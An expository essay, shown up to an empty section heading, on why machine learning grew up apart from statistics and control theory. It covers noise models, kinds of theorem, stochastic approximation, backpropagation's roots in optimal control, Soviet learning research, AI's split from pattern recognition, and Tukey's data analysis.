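# Why machine learning grew up outside statistics and control theory

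## The claim, and what proofs and noise models do

Machine learning is the branch of computing that builds programs which learn from experience. Dietterich (1996), in *Machine Learning*, recommends it for situations where a program's designers cannot anticipate exactly how the program should behave. For instance, nobody can write down rules for reading every person's handwriting, so a programmer supplies a general formula with many adjustable numbers, and a procedure sets those numbers from thousands of labelled examples.

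Statistics and control theory are older disciplines that work on closely related problems. Statisticians draw conclusions from data that vary by chance, and try to measure how far those conclusions might be off. Control theorists study feedback, the use of a system's own measured output to steer it. University of Waterloo's *What is Control Theory?* uses the standard example of cruise control. A controller compares the speedometer reading with the chosen speed and gives the engine more fuel when the car is too slow.

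Machine learning took shape mostly in computer science, with its own conferences and journals, although it overlaps heavily with statistics and control theory. In *Rise of the Machines*, the statistician Larry Wasserman gives statistics and machine learning the same definition, the science of learning from data. Control theory overlaps in a similar way with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to act by trial and error from a numerical reward.

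One explanation is that statistics and control theory could have absorbed machine learning but failed to, because their members distrusted methods that lacked either proofs or a noise model (an assumption about the random part of the data). Friedman (1997), in *Data Mining and Statistics*, made a version of this criticism of his own field, statistics, and Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, developed it into a contrast between two cultures.

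The explanation bundles three assertions, and any of them could be false while the others are true.

- Statisticians and control theorists had much of the necessary mathematics by the 1960s. The dates of papers and theorems can settle this.
- They met the new methods and turned them away. Evidence would be hostile reviews, rejected manuscripts and courses that nobody taught. A discipline whose members never heard of a method, or had no computer fast enough to try it, did not turn it away.
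- They did so for want of a proof or a noise model. Motive is the hardest part to establish, since a referee who finds a paper dull, or foreign to the journal, may still write that it lacks a theorem.

The verdict could also differ between the two disciplines.

The meaning of "absorb" here comes from Friedman, who lists what it would take, at a minimum, for statistics to count a subject as its own: articles in its journals, teaching of the practice to undergraduates, teaching of the research topics to graduate students, and jobs, tenure and awards for people who do the work well. This standard is demanding and useful because a few gifted individuals cannot meet it for a whole discipline. Friedman grants that individual statisticians had contributed to many of the neighbouring fields that statistics as a whole never embraced. The four conditions also apply to control theory with little change.

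### A line through four points

A small example shows what a noise model does. Suppose someone measures a quantity $y$ at four values of $x$ and gets (1, 1.1), (2, 1.9), (3, 3.2) and (4, 3.8). The method of least squares picks the straight line that makes the sum of the squared vertical misses as small as possible. Here that line is

$$\hat{y} = 0.15 + 0.94x.$$

Up to this point everything is arithmetic. Any four points with different values of $x$ have a least-squares line, whatever produced them.

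To estimate how far 0.94 might be from the true slope, a statistician usually assumes that a true line exists and that each measurement equals the height of that line plus an error. The statistician also assumes that the errors are independent of one another and follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean zero and the same variance throughout. These assumptions about the errors are the noise model. Breiman calls the line and the noise model together a data model, a stated random process that is supposed to have produced the data.

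The four misses are 0.01, −0.13, 0.23 and −0.11, and their squares add up to 0.082. Fitting a line to the four points means estimating two numbers, so the sum is divided by 4 − 2 = 2, which gives an estimated error variance of 0.041. The standard error of the slope is then about 0.09. With so few data, the multiplier for 95% confidence is large, 4.30, and the interval is about 0.55 to 1.33. If the noise model is right and somebody repeated the exercise many times with fresh errors, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true slope.

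The 95% figure depends on the model's assumptions. If the four values are successive readings from an instrument that slowly drifts, the errors are not independent. The formula still returns 0.55 to 1.33, but the 95% is no longer justified, and four points are far too few to reveal the dependence. The British statistician David Cox, who defended the use of models in a reply to Breiman, conceded that intervals of this kind describe the uncertainty under idealised conditions and are often lower bounds to the real uncertainty.

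A machine learning practitioner would more likely ask how well the line predicts. Suppose a fifth measurement, (5, 5.6), was left out of the fitting to serve as a tiny held-out test set. The line predicts 4.85, an error of 0.75, which is more than three times its largest error on the four points used to fit it.

Some gap like this is normal, since the fitting procedure chose the line to suit the first four points. In an extreme case, a cubic curve can pass through all four points exactly, so its error on them is zero. At $x = 5$, however, it gives 2.5, which is wrong by 3.1. The cubic has fitted the noise in the data along with the trend. This is called overfitting, and the errors on the original four points don't show it.

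The practitioner wants to know the generalisation error, which is the expected error of a fitted rule on new data from the same source. Breiman defines it as the error on an infinitely large test set. A finite test set gives an estimate of it without assuming that the noise is normally distributed, that its variance is constant or that the true relationship is linear. Breiman calls a rule an algorithmic model when it is judged this way and the process behind the data is left unknown.

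The line missed the test point by 0.75 whatever one assumes, but using that figure to forecast later errors requires assuming that the test data and the later data come from the same source, usually as independent draws from one probability distribution. There is reason to doubt that here, since the fitted points lie between 1 and 4 and the test point lies outside that range. The forecast is probably too high if future cases fall between 1 and 4, and useless if they fall near 50. A single test point also gives no idea of how much the error varies from case to case.

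The same number can also look different under the two approaches. Under the noise model, a 95% interval for a new measurement at $x = 5$ runs from about 3.5 to 6.2, so a value of 5.6 is unremarkable. The held-out error doesn't measure how precisely we know the slope, and neither figure explains why $y$ rises with $x$.

Larger test sets help, but they can also mislead. *Statistical Inference and Data Mining* (Glymour, Madigan and colleagues, 1996) describes a project to predict which hospital patients with pneumonia would die. The researchers split a large medical database into a training set and a test set, and a neural network (a formula built from layers of simple connected units) beat several other methods on the test set. Its lead was due to chance in how the data had been split. When the researchers repeated the exercise over many random splits of the same proportions, the network's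 average performance was comparable to that of logistic regression, a standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes.

### Four kinds of theorem

Someone who complains that a method "has no proof" may want any of several theorems, so we need to know which one they meant before judging who demanded what.

An estimator, a recipe that turns data into an estimate, is consistent if its estimates almost certainly converge to the correct value as the sample grows without limit. The slope of the least-squares line is consistent under much weaker conditions than the interval required. For example, the errors need not follow a bell curve. But consistency concerns only the limit, so it guarantees nothing about an estimate from four points. Glymour and colleagues point out that heuristic methods, which people use because they tend to work, carry no guarantee of ever converging on the right answer,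 and that such methods are common in statistics as well as in machine learning.

Convergence of an algorithm is a separate matter of whether a computation reaches the intended answer on the data in hand. This is hardly an issue when fitting a straight line, because a formula gives the minimum directly. Convergence matters more for harder problems, such as fitting two overlapping bell curves to the heights of a mixed crowd. Statisticians commonly do this with the EM algorithm, which alternates between guessing which curve each person belongs to and refitting the curves to those guesses. Wasserman observes that statisticians regard this problem as solved, although nothing guarantees that the algorithm will find the best fit. He calls it "a shot in the dark". By his account, machine learning researchers say "solved" only when they have an algorithm that provably finishes in reasonable time,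 with a theorem on how many observations it needs for a given accuracy.

That fits poorly with the simple view that statisticians care about rigor and programmers don't. Wasserman is describing theoretical machine learning after it had matured, so his remark is weak evidence about the 1960s or the 1980s. But it shows that a statistician can insist on one kind of theorem and be relaxed about another.

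Control engineers care most about stability. Åström and Murray (2006), in a draft textbook on feedback, explain it as the requirement that "bounded disturbances give bounded errors". Cruise control will serve again. Let $e_t$ be the error in the car's speed at second $t$, let the controller remove a fraction $k$ of that error each second, and let $d_t$ be the push from the slope of the road:

$$e_{t+1} = (1-k)\,e_t + d_t.$$

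If $k = 0.2$ and the road never changes the speed by more than 0.5 km/h in a second, the error eventually falls to 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 km/h or less, whatever the sequence of hills. This is a simple stability proof. It assumes a limit on the size of the disturbance and uses no probabilities, so a control theorist can demand a proof without demanding a noise model.

The proof applies to the designer's equation, which may not match the car's behaviour. With $k = 1.5$, the controller overcorrects, but each swing is half the size of the last, so the error dies away. If the speed reading arrives one second late, a delay the equation leaves out, the swings grow by about 22% a second instead. Control engineers call the controlled system the *plant* and call behaviour omitted from the equation *unmodelled dynamics*.

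Bounds on generalisation error come closest to what a user of machine learning wants. An example is a theorem of Vladimir Vapnik's that Breiman singles out as elegant. It concerns the support vector machine, a method that separates two classes of cases by the boundary lying as far as possible from the nearest cases on either side. Those nearest cases are the support vectors. When a perfect separation exists, the expected error rate on new cases is at most

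$$\frac{\text{expected number of support vectors}}{N-1},$$

where $N$ is the number of training cases. With 1,001 cases and an average of 50 support vectors, that makes 5%. The bound holds for any probability distribution, provided that the cases are independent draws from it, which makes it a distribution-free guarantee. It is also an average over all the training sets that somebody might have drawn, so an unlucky one can do worse.

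### Reasons to ask for a proof

A theorem covers every case that meets its conditions, including those nobody has tested. This matters a great deal where an untested case could bring down an aircraft. Feedback calls for particular caution. Åström and Murray note that feedback systems often behave counterintuitively because their parts influence each other, and that badly applied feedback can cause oscillations or runaway behaviour. According to a handbook chapter by Teel, Georgiou and colleagues (2011), the strength of one branch of stability theory is that it can be used to predict how a feedback system will behave from only rough information about its components.

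Conditions also mark where a method stops working, and sometimes where every method does. Wasserman and his collaborators studied how to recover a smooth shape from points scattered on or near it. For a curve, their results imply that going from 100 points to 10,000 cuts the worst-case error of the best possible method roughly 10,000-fold if the points lie exactly on the curve. The reduction is about 22-fold if noise pushes the points off at right angles to the curve, and only twofold if the noise is Gaussian. Comparing algorithms on a test set could not have shown that Gaussian noise makes the problem nearly hopeless for all of them.

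For some questions, no test set exists. Cox's example was how cutting the medical use of X-rays by a tenth would affect cancer in the United States. Existing records date from before any such cut, so a rule can predict held-out records perfectly and still be wrong about the policy. Answering the question also takes some understanding of the underlying process, and a model is one way of stating it. Bradley Efron, another statistician who replied to Breiman, wrote that new methods always look better than old ones in experiments without theory, because it is easy to pick favourable examples without meaning to, or to spend less effort on tuning the old standard.

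These are good reasons to want a proof, but it is less clear that they are good reasons to refuse a method that lacks one. Poole and Mackworth, in *A Brief History of Artificial Intelligence*, observe that sophisticated algorithms with sound theoretical motives sometimes fail in real use, and that nobody would find this out without building them. Newell (1983), a founder of artificial intelligence, counted the use of programs as experimental vehicles among the field's striking innovations, while reporting the common complaint that it had no theory worthy of the name. Domingos, in *A Few Useful Things to Know about Machine Learning*, writes that successful applications need a good deal of "black art" that is hard to find in textbooks, and sets out twelve lessons that practitioners and researchers have learned.

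The disagreement, then, is mostly about timing. Proof-centred researchers accept a method once somebody has proved a theorem about it, while practice-centred researchers accept it once it does well in experiments, and the theorem may come decades later or never. This division does not follow the boundaries between disciplines. In *A statistical perspective on data mining*, Hosking, Pednault and Sudan count three approaches to machine learning that developed largely independently, all of which centre on theorems: classical statistics, Vapnik's theory and the computational learning theory of computer scientists.

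## Shared beginnings and the separation of AI, 1950 to 1971

Between 1951 and 1960 two statisticians, two electrical engineers and a psychologist published versions of what now looks like a single learning procedure. In modern notation it is

$$w \leftarrow w - \gamma\,\nabla Q(x, w).$$

Here $w$ stands for the adjustable numbers, usually called weights, and $x$ for one observation. $Q(x,w)$ measures how badly the current weights perform on that observation, and the gradient $\nabla Q$ gives the slope of $Q$ with respect to each weight. For each observation in turn, the program moves the weights slightly in the direction that reduces $Q$, and the step size $\gamma$ sets how far they move. Engineers still train neural networks with refinements of this rule.

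### One rule in three fields

The statistical version came first, and it concerned the design of experiments. Robbins and Monro (1951), in *A Stochastic Approximation Method*, imagined an experimenter who chooses a level $x$, observes a noisy response $y$, and wants the level at which the average response equals a target $\alpha$. It might be the dose of a drug to which half of all animals respond. After the $n$th trial the experimenter sets

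$$x_{n+1} = x_n + a_n(\alpha - y_n),$$

where, in the drug example, $y_n$ is 1 if the animal responds and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the first dose is 10 mg and the steps are $a_n = 4/n$. A response lowers the next dose to 8 mg. If the second animal doesn't respond, the dose goes up to 9 mg, and a response from the third brings it down to about 8.3 mg.

The steps have to satisfy two conditions:

$$\sum_n a_n = \infty, \qquad \sum_n a_n^2 < \infty.$$

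The first condition ensures that the steps can add up to any distance. Steps of $4/n^2$ would violate it, because the dose could never move more than about 3.3 mg in total, and an experimenter who started 5 mg away from the right dose would never get there. The second condition makes the steps shrink fast enough for the noise to average out. With a constant step, the dose would keep fluctuating forever. Robbins and Monro proved that the average squared distance from the right level tends to zero, whatever the starting point. They assumed that the responses stay within fixed limits, that the average response never falls as the level rises, and that it is rising at the target.

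Robbins and Monro did not assume a bell curve, and they considered it an advantage that their method was "distribution-free". They contrasted it with ordinary regression, in which the statistician assumes that the average response follows a known form such as a straight line. So in 1951 the *Annals of Mathematical Statistics* published a learning procedure with hardly any noise model. The procedure came with a proof, and we can't tell from one paper whether the editors would have accepted it without one.

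The general rule for a single weight is a case of this procedure. Minimising the average of $Q$ means finding the weight at which the average gradient is zero. With $\alpha = 0$ and the gradient on the $n$th observation as $y_n$, the formula becomes $w \leftarrow w - \gamma\nabla Q$. If $Q$ is half the squared distance between $w$ and the observation, and the step size is $1/n$, then $w$ is the running average of the data. Half a century later, Lai (2003) reviewed the method for a statistics journal in *Stochastic approximation* and named optimisation, control and signal processing as the subjects in which it had become important.

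The engineers Widrow and Hoff built Adaline, a machine about the size of a lunch pail, at Stanford and described it in *Adaptive Switching Circuits* (1960). An operator drew a crude letter on a grid of sixteen switches, and the machine added up the inputs, each multiplied by a weight that the operator could set with a knob. A meter showed how far the sum was from the desired value. The operator then adjusted all seventeen knobs (one for each switch and one for a constant) so that each removed a seventeenth of the error, and moved on to the next letter. Widrow and Hoff wrote that the procedure "requires no thought on the part of the operator".

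With a single weight, let $Q = \tfrac12(y - wx)^2$. The rule becomes

$$w \leftarrow w + \gamma\,(y - wx)\,x.$$

If the weight starts at $w = 0$, with $x = 2$, $y = 3$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, the prediction is 0 and the error is 3. The new weight is $0 + 0.1 \times 3 \times 2 = 0.6$, so the new prediction is 1.2 and the error is 1.8. A second step on the same example reduces the error to 1.08. Each step multiplies the error by $1 - \gamma x^2 = 0.6$, as in the cruise-control equation with $k = 0.4$ and a flat road. A step size of 0.25 would remove the error in one step, as the knob-turning procedure did, and a step size above 0.5 would make the error grow.

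Widrow and Hoff themselves drew the search for good weights as a feedback loop and worked out when the loop is stable. They also derived a formula for how much performance suffers when the machine learns from few examples, using a noise model with uncorrelated, normally distributed errors. The formula gave a rule of thumb that training takes several times as many patterns as there are inputs. The noise model helped them predict how well Adaline would do, but the machine itself ran without one. A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had already used a similar gradient method, later known as the MIT rule, to adjust aircraft controllers in flight.

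The psychologist was Frank Rosenblatt of Cornell, whose perceptron was a machine for recognising letters. It too computed a weighted sum, and it assigned each pattern $x$ to one of two classes by the sign of that sum. With the correct class written as $y = +1$ or $-1$, the learning rule leaves the weights $w$ unchanged after a right answer and replaces them with $w + yx$ after a wrong one. This is the same update with $\gamma = 1$ and a $Q$ that is zero for correct answers and $-y\,(w \cdot x)$ for mistakes.

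Fradkov's *Early History of Machine Learning* (2020) credits Rosenblatt with the first mathematical study of the perceptron, although Albert Novikoff's 1962 theorem became better known. Suppose a boundary through the origin separates the two classes and passes no closer than 0.1 to any example, and no example lies more than 1 from the origin. Then the perceptron makes at most $(1/0.1)^2 = 100$ mistakes, regardless of the number or order of examples. The theorem involves no probabilities. If no boundary through the origin separates the classes, however, the weights never settle.

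### Backpropagation in optimal control

All of these machines adjusted a single layer of weights. In a network with several layers, an early weight affects the output only through the later layers, so the effect of changing it is harder to calculate. Control theorists had faced this difficulty in optimal control, where the task is to choose the sequence of settings that gives the best final result, such as the angle of a rocket's thrust at each moment of a flight. Each setting changes the rocket's later path, and therefore the effect of every setting that follows.

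Henry Kelley and Arthur Bryson published gradient methods for such problems in 1960 and 1961. According to Jürgen Schmidhuber's survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), these methods apply the chain rule of calculus one stage at a time, and Stuart Dreyfus gave a simpler derivation in 1962 that uses only the chain rule.

A chain with two stages shows the calculation. Let

$$x_1 = (w_1x_0)^2, \qquad x_2 = w_2x_1, \qquad Q = \tfrac12(x_2 - y)^2,$$

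with $x_0 = 1$, $w_1 = 2$, $w_2 = 0.5$ and a target of $y = 3$. Working forwards, $x_1 = 4$ and $x_2 = 2$, so the output is too low by 1. Now work backwards, and let $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_1$ be the rates at which $Q$ changes with $x_2$ and $x_1$:

$$\lambda_2 = x_2 - y = -1, \qquad \lambda_1 = \lambda_2 w_2 = -0.5.$$

The slope for each weight then needs only the $\lambda$ of its own stage:

$$\frac{\partial Q}{\partial w_2} = \lambda_2x_1 = -4, \qquad \frac{\partial Q}{\partial w_1} = \lambda_1 \cdot 2w_1x_0^2 = -2.$$

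A step of size 0.05 changes $w_2$ to 0.7 and $w_1$ to 2.1. The output becomes 3.09, and the error shrinks from 1 to 0.09.

Control theorists call $x_0$, $x_1$ and $x_2$ successive states of the plant, the two $w$'s control settings, and the $\lambda$'s costates. Machine learning researchers call the stages layers, the $w$'s weights, and the backward calculation backpropagation. *Optimal Control Theoretic Neural Optimizer* (2025) uses this correspondence to treat network training as a control problem. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (2026) shows that the match is exact by deriving backpropagation as the equation that the costates obey.

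The backward pass greatly reduces the computation needed in a large network. A network with one input, ten layers of ten units and one output, with every unit connected to every unit in the next layer, has 920 connections but ten billion paths from input to output. An early weight affects the output through a great many of these paths. The backward pass accounts for them by going over each connection once, without listing the paths.

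Control theorists had the mathematics of backpropagation by the early 1960s. *Neural ODEs as Feedback Policies for Nonlinear Optimal Control* (2022) traces the first derivations to Kelley and Bryson's method, and *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) finds its essence even earlier, in the maximum principle, a theorem on optimal control by Lev Pontryagin's group in Moscow. Machine learning researchers later reinvented backpropagation several times before David Rumelhart and his colleagues made it famous in 1986.

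It is much less clear that control theorists rejected anything. In a typical flight problem, the engineer knows the equations of the system and wants the best plan for one flight. In machine learning, nobody knows the equations, and the weights have to work on examples the program has never seen. The calculation is the same, but somebody had to think of using it for machine learning. Schmidhuber's survey cites a preliminary discussion of the method for neural networks by Paul Werbos in 1974, more than a decade after Kelley's paper. Control theorists in 1960 probably had no such proposal to reject. Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), writing for control theorists in *Deep learning from a control vantage point*, say that researchers noticed the connection in the 1980s.

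### Learning in Soviet control institutes

Many Soviet control theorists took up learning. Fradkov and Polyak, in *Adaptive and Robust Control in the USSR*, recall that most of the country's leading control experts changed research direction in the 1960s. Politics helped, because cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, had become fashionable under Khrushchev's thaw, and new journals and departments were opening.

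In 1965 Yakov Tsypkin, a control theorist in Moscow, gave the scientific reason to study learning, which for him was the lack of a noise model. In the early, "happier" days of the subject, he wrote, engineers assumed they knew the equations of the plant and the forces acting on it. Then they had to admit that the disturbances were random. By the 1960s they faced plants whose equations and disturbances they did not know and sometimes could not measure in advance, even statistically.

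Three groups did much of the work.

- Mark Aizerman, Emmanuel Braverman and Lev Rozonoer worked at the control institute in Moscow. They separated classes of objects after transforming the data into a new space, where a simple boundary could do the work of a complicated one in the original space.
- Alexander Lerner's group at the same institute included Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. By 1964 they had the idea behind the support vector machine.
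- Vladimir Yakubovich's laboratory in Leningrad treated each training example as an inequality for the weights to satisfy. If an example already satisfies its inequality, the weights stay put, and otherwise they move. Under suitable conditions the number of corrections is finite even if the examples never end.

Yakubovich's group used its methods on handwriting and aerial photographs, and then carried the same mathematics over to controllers that adjust themselves.

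Tsypkin showed that a large number of these algorithms were one algorithm. He defined learning as the minimisation of an average risk,

$$J(w) = \mathbb{E}\,[Q(x,w)],$$

where the average runs over all the observations that the source might produce. Nobody can compute $J$ without knowing the probability distribution of the data. But each new observation supplies a noisy reading of its slope, so the rule $w \leftarrow w - \gamma\nabla Q$ moves downhill on average. Robbins and Monro's conditions on the step sizes then guarantee convergence, provided that $J$ is convex (bowl-shaped) and doesn't grow too fast. A choice of $Q$ gives a particular algorithm. Half the squared error gives Widrow and Hoff's, for example.

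A noise model was still useful in this scheme. Fradkov and Polyak explain that if the engineer knows the distribution of the noise, it determines the best $Q$, which for normally distributed noise is the squared error. If the engineer wrongly assumes normal noise, a few wild readings can do great damage. With the squared error, a reading that is off by 100 changes the weights a hundred times as much as one that is off by 1, while with the absolute error both change them equally. Tsypkin and Boris Polyak later published versions of the algorithm that withstand such readings.

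For a time, Soviet control theory did well on most of Friedman's tests for absorbing a subject. The journal *Automation and Remote Control* published Lerner and Vapnik's first paper on learning in 1963. Researchers made careers in the field, and the Leningrad symposium on adaptive systems grew from 41 talks in 1972 to 277 in 1976. These researchers cared a great deal about proofs and responded to learning machines by proving theorems about them. So caring about proofs doesn't by itself keep a discipline away from machine learning.

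Theorems can still steer a discipline towards some methods. Those of the 1960s mostly concerned separable classes or bowl-shaped risks, neither of which can be assumed for networks with several layers. Rozonoer explained Pontryagin's maximum principle to engineers in 1959, and five years later he was publishing on pattern recognition. Both parts of the later method for training deep networks were available to him, yet Fradkov mentions no attempt to combine them. The reason is unknown, though slow computers would be enough to explain it.

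Fradkov goes further and argues that learning algorithms with guaranteed convergence arose within control theory. I think this claim is stronger than his own evidence supports.

As Fradkov notes, the convergence results that Tsypkin relied on came from mathematical statistics, and Rosenblatt was a psychologist. Fradkov's claim holds only under his broad definition of control, which includes optimisation and several other subjects. He was also a participant, having worked on pattern recognition and adaptive control in the 1960s. But he is right that control theorists were among the founders of machine learning, a fact that histories centred on American computer science tend to omit.

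### How AI left pattern recognition behind

In the United States, the communities mixed at first. Newell recalled in 1983 that through the early 1960s everyone interested in mechanising thought knew everyone else's work and went to the same conferences. He described the later separation as a series of disputes, four of which gradually merged into one.

The central dispute was whether to describe intelligence with continuous quantities, such as the weights of a network or the variables of a differential equation, or with programs that manipulate symbols, as a chess program manipulates pieces and moves. People who worked with continuous systems tended to study recognition, take an interest in learning, and look to the physiology of the brain for ideas. People who worked with symbols tended to study problem-solving, build programs that performed a task without learning it, and look to psychology.

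According to Newell, these preferences had become institutional divisions by about 1965. The continuous side went to electrical engineering departments, and the symbolic side, which kept the name artificial intelligence, went to the new computer science departments. In 1971 the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, meeting in London, decided to stop accepting papers purely on pattern recognition. Newell thought the decision only confirmed a split that already existed, though he also thought that by almost any account the two sides should have been a single field.

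Another dispute Newell describes, over heuristics and algorithms, is closer to the question of proof. Good engineers were usually expected to analyse a problem until they found the best solution and then program it. AI researchers gave their programs rules of thumb that might fail, which many people found odd or even frivolous. The logician Hao Wang wrote a theorem-proving program that used results from mathematical logic and did much better than the Logic Theorist, an early AI program by Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw. AI researchers replied that they wanted to know how people solve such problems. In this dispute, the people who distrusted methods without guarantees were mostly other computer scientists, and Newell thought their distrust isolated AI within computer science but did not drive it out.

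Newell warned that he was a partisan, that his dates were rough and that an "issue" is at best a sign of what many scientists believed. Still, his list includes AI's splits from cybernetics, pattern recognition, linguistics and parts of psychology, but not a split from statistics. If statisticians had turned AI away, Newell, one of AI's founders, apparently did not think it worth listing.

A common textbook explanation emphasizes the fields' different tools. Control theorists used calculus and matrix algebra, which suit systems with a fixed set of continuous variables, and took up problems that fitted those tools. Language and planning did not fit, but researchers could approach them with logic and programming. On this account, AI was also partly a revolt against the limits of control theory and statistics, so some of the rejection came from AI researchers.

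This explains chess programs and theorem provers well, but it explains the fate of learning much less well. Recognising a letter from sixteen switches suits the tools of control theory, as Adaline and the Soviet work showed. Newell's account seems to explain learning better: AI researchers had the label and the new departments, and they found recognition shallow compared with problem-solving.

### Pattern recognition on its own

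Pattern recognition continued separately from AI, and much of today's machine learning descends from it. Mendon-Plasek (2023), in *Irreducible worlds of inexhaustible meaning*, finds that researchers in the field were using the term "machine learning" by 1953. He also dates the separation earlier than Newell does, describing AI, cybernetics and pattern recognition as distinct but overlapping by the mid-1950s.

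The field's standard problem was reading printed and handwritten characters, and its practitioners placed little value on proofs. They trusted a machine if it kept working on new characters (Mendon-Plasek, 2020, *Mechanized Significance and Machine Learning*). Many built prototypes for a particular customer, and they complained that the theorists wrote in a "theorem-proof, theorem-proof" style.

The theorists had taken their main idea, a central concept of machine learning, from statistics. In the 1940s Abraham Wald had recast statistical inference as a game against nature, in which each wrong decision carries a loss. C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, applied this to character recognition in 1957. If a machine reads a 4 as an asterisk, somebody will probably notice, but if it reads the 4 as a 9, the error may pass into the accounts. Chow therefore assigned a loss to each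 kind of mistake and looked for the rule with the lowest expected loss. These losses play the same role as Tsypkin's $Q$. According to Mendon-Plasek, the builders largely ignored the theory until the early 1970s.

As a result, they had no agreed way to compare machines. At the Stanford Research Institute, John Munson's group trained a system on handwritten characters from twelve people and tested it on characters from four others, and it got 80% right. Munson knew that the figure depended on how his group had collected and scanned the characters, so it was of little use for comparing his system with others. A few researchers, including W. H. Highleyman of Bell Laboratories, shared data, but most used their own.

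Researchers in pattern recognition also had trouble defining their field. The work had low prestige, and some of the early researchers did it in their lunch hours. Much of the funding was tied to particular military or commercial tasks, while the leading AI laboratories had freer funding from the Defense Department's research agency. In 1971, the year of the London decision, Lerner gave a paper about a "crisis" in the theory of pattern recognition. He argued that learning was no longer mysterious because it had turned out to be the minimisation of a loss, which raised the question of what was new about the field.

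### What Minsky and Papert proved

The best-known attack on learning machines also came from inside AI. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT proved a series of theorems about what perceptrons cannot do. The simplest example is "exclusive or", which asks a unit with two inputs to answer 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Suppose that the unit answers 1 whenever $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b \ge 0$. The four cases then require

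$$b < 0, \quad w_1 + b \ge 0, \quad w_2 + b \ge 0, \quad w_1 + w_2 + b < 0.$$

Adding the two middle conditions gives $w_1 + w_2 + 2b \ge 0$, so $w_1 + w_2 + b \ge -b > 0$, which contradicts the last one. No choice of weights satisfies all the conditions, so training cannot find one.

Rosenblatt's machines were more elaborate than this, with a fixed layer of detectors between the image and the adjustable weights. Minsky and Papert also analyzed these machines and proved, for example, that they need at least one detector that takes input from every point in an image to tell whether the number of black points is odd or even.

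Minsky and Papert's theorems about perceptrons are correct, but they don't apply to networks with several layers of adjustable weights. Such a network can compute exclusive or with two extra units. The first outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, the second outputs 1 only if both are, and the final unit outputs 1 if the first is on and the second is off. Nobody yet had a practical general method for training such networks. Minsky and Papert suspected, wrongly, that the extension to several layers would prove sterile, but they offered this as an intuitive judgement for others to test.

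One obstacle was that a perceptron's output jumps from 0 to 1, so its slope is zero almost everywhere and the chain rule gives no information about how to adjust the weights. Kelley and Bryson's method does work with smooth units. Bryson and Yu-Chi Ho published a textbook explaining the method to control engineers in 1969, the same year *Perceptrons* appeared.

Fradkov blames the book for a worldwide fall in AI funding that lasted more than two decades. That is hard to believe, because the book criticised only one branch of AI, although research on neural networks did shrink afterwards. The book also cannot have caused the separation of AI from pattern recognition, which according to Newell was complete four years before it came out.

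## Statistics turns to mathematics and doubts automatic methods, 1945 to 1984

Statisticians came out of the Second World War with a strong record of practical work, such as checking the quality of munitions. In *How We Became Instrumentalists (Again)*, Jones (2018) describes how the statistician Harold Hotelling and others, including Mina Rees, who ran the US Navy's funding of mathematics, used that record to win money and prestige for a more theoretical kind of statistics. People who cared mainly about analysing data often worked elsewhere, in company laboratories and engineering departments.

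### Procedures proved to be good

Mathematical statisticians looked for procedures they could prove were the best possible. Jerzy Neyman, who built up statistics at Berkeley, had shown with Egon Pearson in 1933 how to find the test most likely to detect an effect for a given rate of false alarms. Abraham Wald's decision theory, which Chow later applied to character recognition, included a weaker standard, admissibility, for problems with no single best rule. A rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every situation and better in some.

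Jack Kiefer, an American statistician who worked on the design of experiments, argued for this approach at the Royal Statistical Society in 1959. He said that if a scientist brought him a problem too hard for the theory, he would offer the best procedure he could think of but would not be satisfied with it, because the aim of the subject was "the determination of procedures which are proved to be good". Some listeners disagreed, including George Barnard, who thought it more rational to start with designs already in use, see what they achieve, and improve on them.

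By 1980 statistics had a standard kind of paper. Breiman became a professor at Berkeley that year, after thirteen years as a consultant, and started reading the *Annals of Statistics*, the leading theoretical journal. He recalled that every article began with "Assume that the data are generated by the following model", followed by mathematics, and that nearly every article in the more applied *Journal of the American Statistical Association* contained the same sentence. Breiman wrote this twenty years later, as a critic, and "every" is probably an exaggeration.

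### Tukey's data analysis

The most prominent dissenter was John Tukey of Princeton and Bell Laboratories. In *The Future of Data Analysis* (1962), he wrote that he had long thought he was a statistician but had come to feel that his main interest was data analysis. By this he meant everything that helps people collect, examine and interpret data, including the useful parts of mathematical statistics.

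Tukey argued that a science needs intellectual content, an understandable organisation, and experience as the final test of validity. Mathematics does not meet the last condition, because its final test is proof. Data analysis meets all three, and Tukey called it a science "defined by a ubiquitous problem rather than by a concrete subject". He concluded that data analysts should behave like other scientists, preferring usefulness to security, accepting that they will be wrong fairly often, and using theorems to guide their judgement but not as proof that a method is valid.

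Tukey also described how methods develop. Somebody notices a problem and tries a technique, other people try rival techniques, and rough comparisons follow. Later still, someone sets a precise criterion and looks for the method that is optimal by it. He wanted statisticians to praise and use work from the early stages, and complained that many paid attention only to the late ones.

Tukey doubted optimal methods because they depend on the noise model. Suppose that many people measure the same length. If their errors are normally distributed, the mean is the best estimate, and the median needs about 157 measurements to be as precise as the mean of 100. Now suppose that a tenth of the measurements are what Tukey called "wild shots", with a standard deviation three times as large as the rest. He pointed out that these contribute as much variance as the other nine-tenths. The mean and the median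 are then almost equally precise. Tukey thought that real wild shots were usually wilder than this, which would make the median better.

He objected to starting every analysis with a probability model, because data can suggest things before anyone has a model for them. He was not against mathematics or confidence intervals. He once proposed at a meeting that statisticians look at how people actually analyse data. An eminent colleague replied that the idea might have merit, but that young statisticians should not indulge in it too much, since it might distort their ideas.

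Tukey wanted to automate much of the work of data analysis. He gave three reasons, which especially struck Hand (2023), a statistician rereading the paper: most people who analyse data are not experts, experts need routine steps to be quick so that they can try new ones, and nobody can automate a procedure without first specifying it completely.

The *Annals of Mathematical Statistics* printed all 67 pages of Tukey's paper, and Hand now regards him as the first data scientist. But his colleagues were slow to change. Jones quotes complaints like Tukey's from John Chambers of Bell Laboratories in 1993 and from Breiman and others a decade later. Tukey came to prefer a separate name for the work, "data analysis". He explained in *Data analysis, computation and mathematics* (1972) that this name let people use probability where they needed it and avoid it where they should.

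### A program that searches for groups

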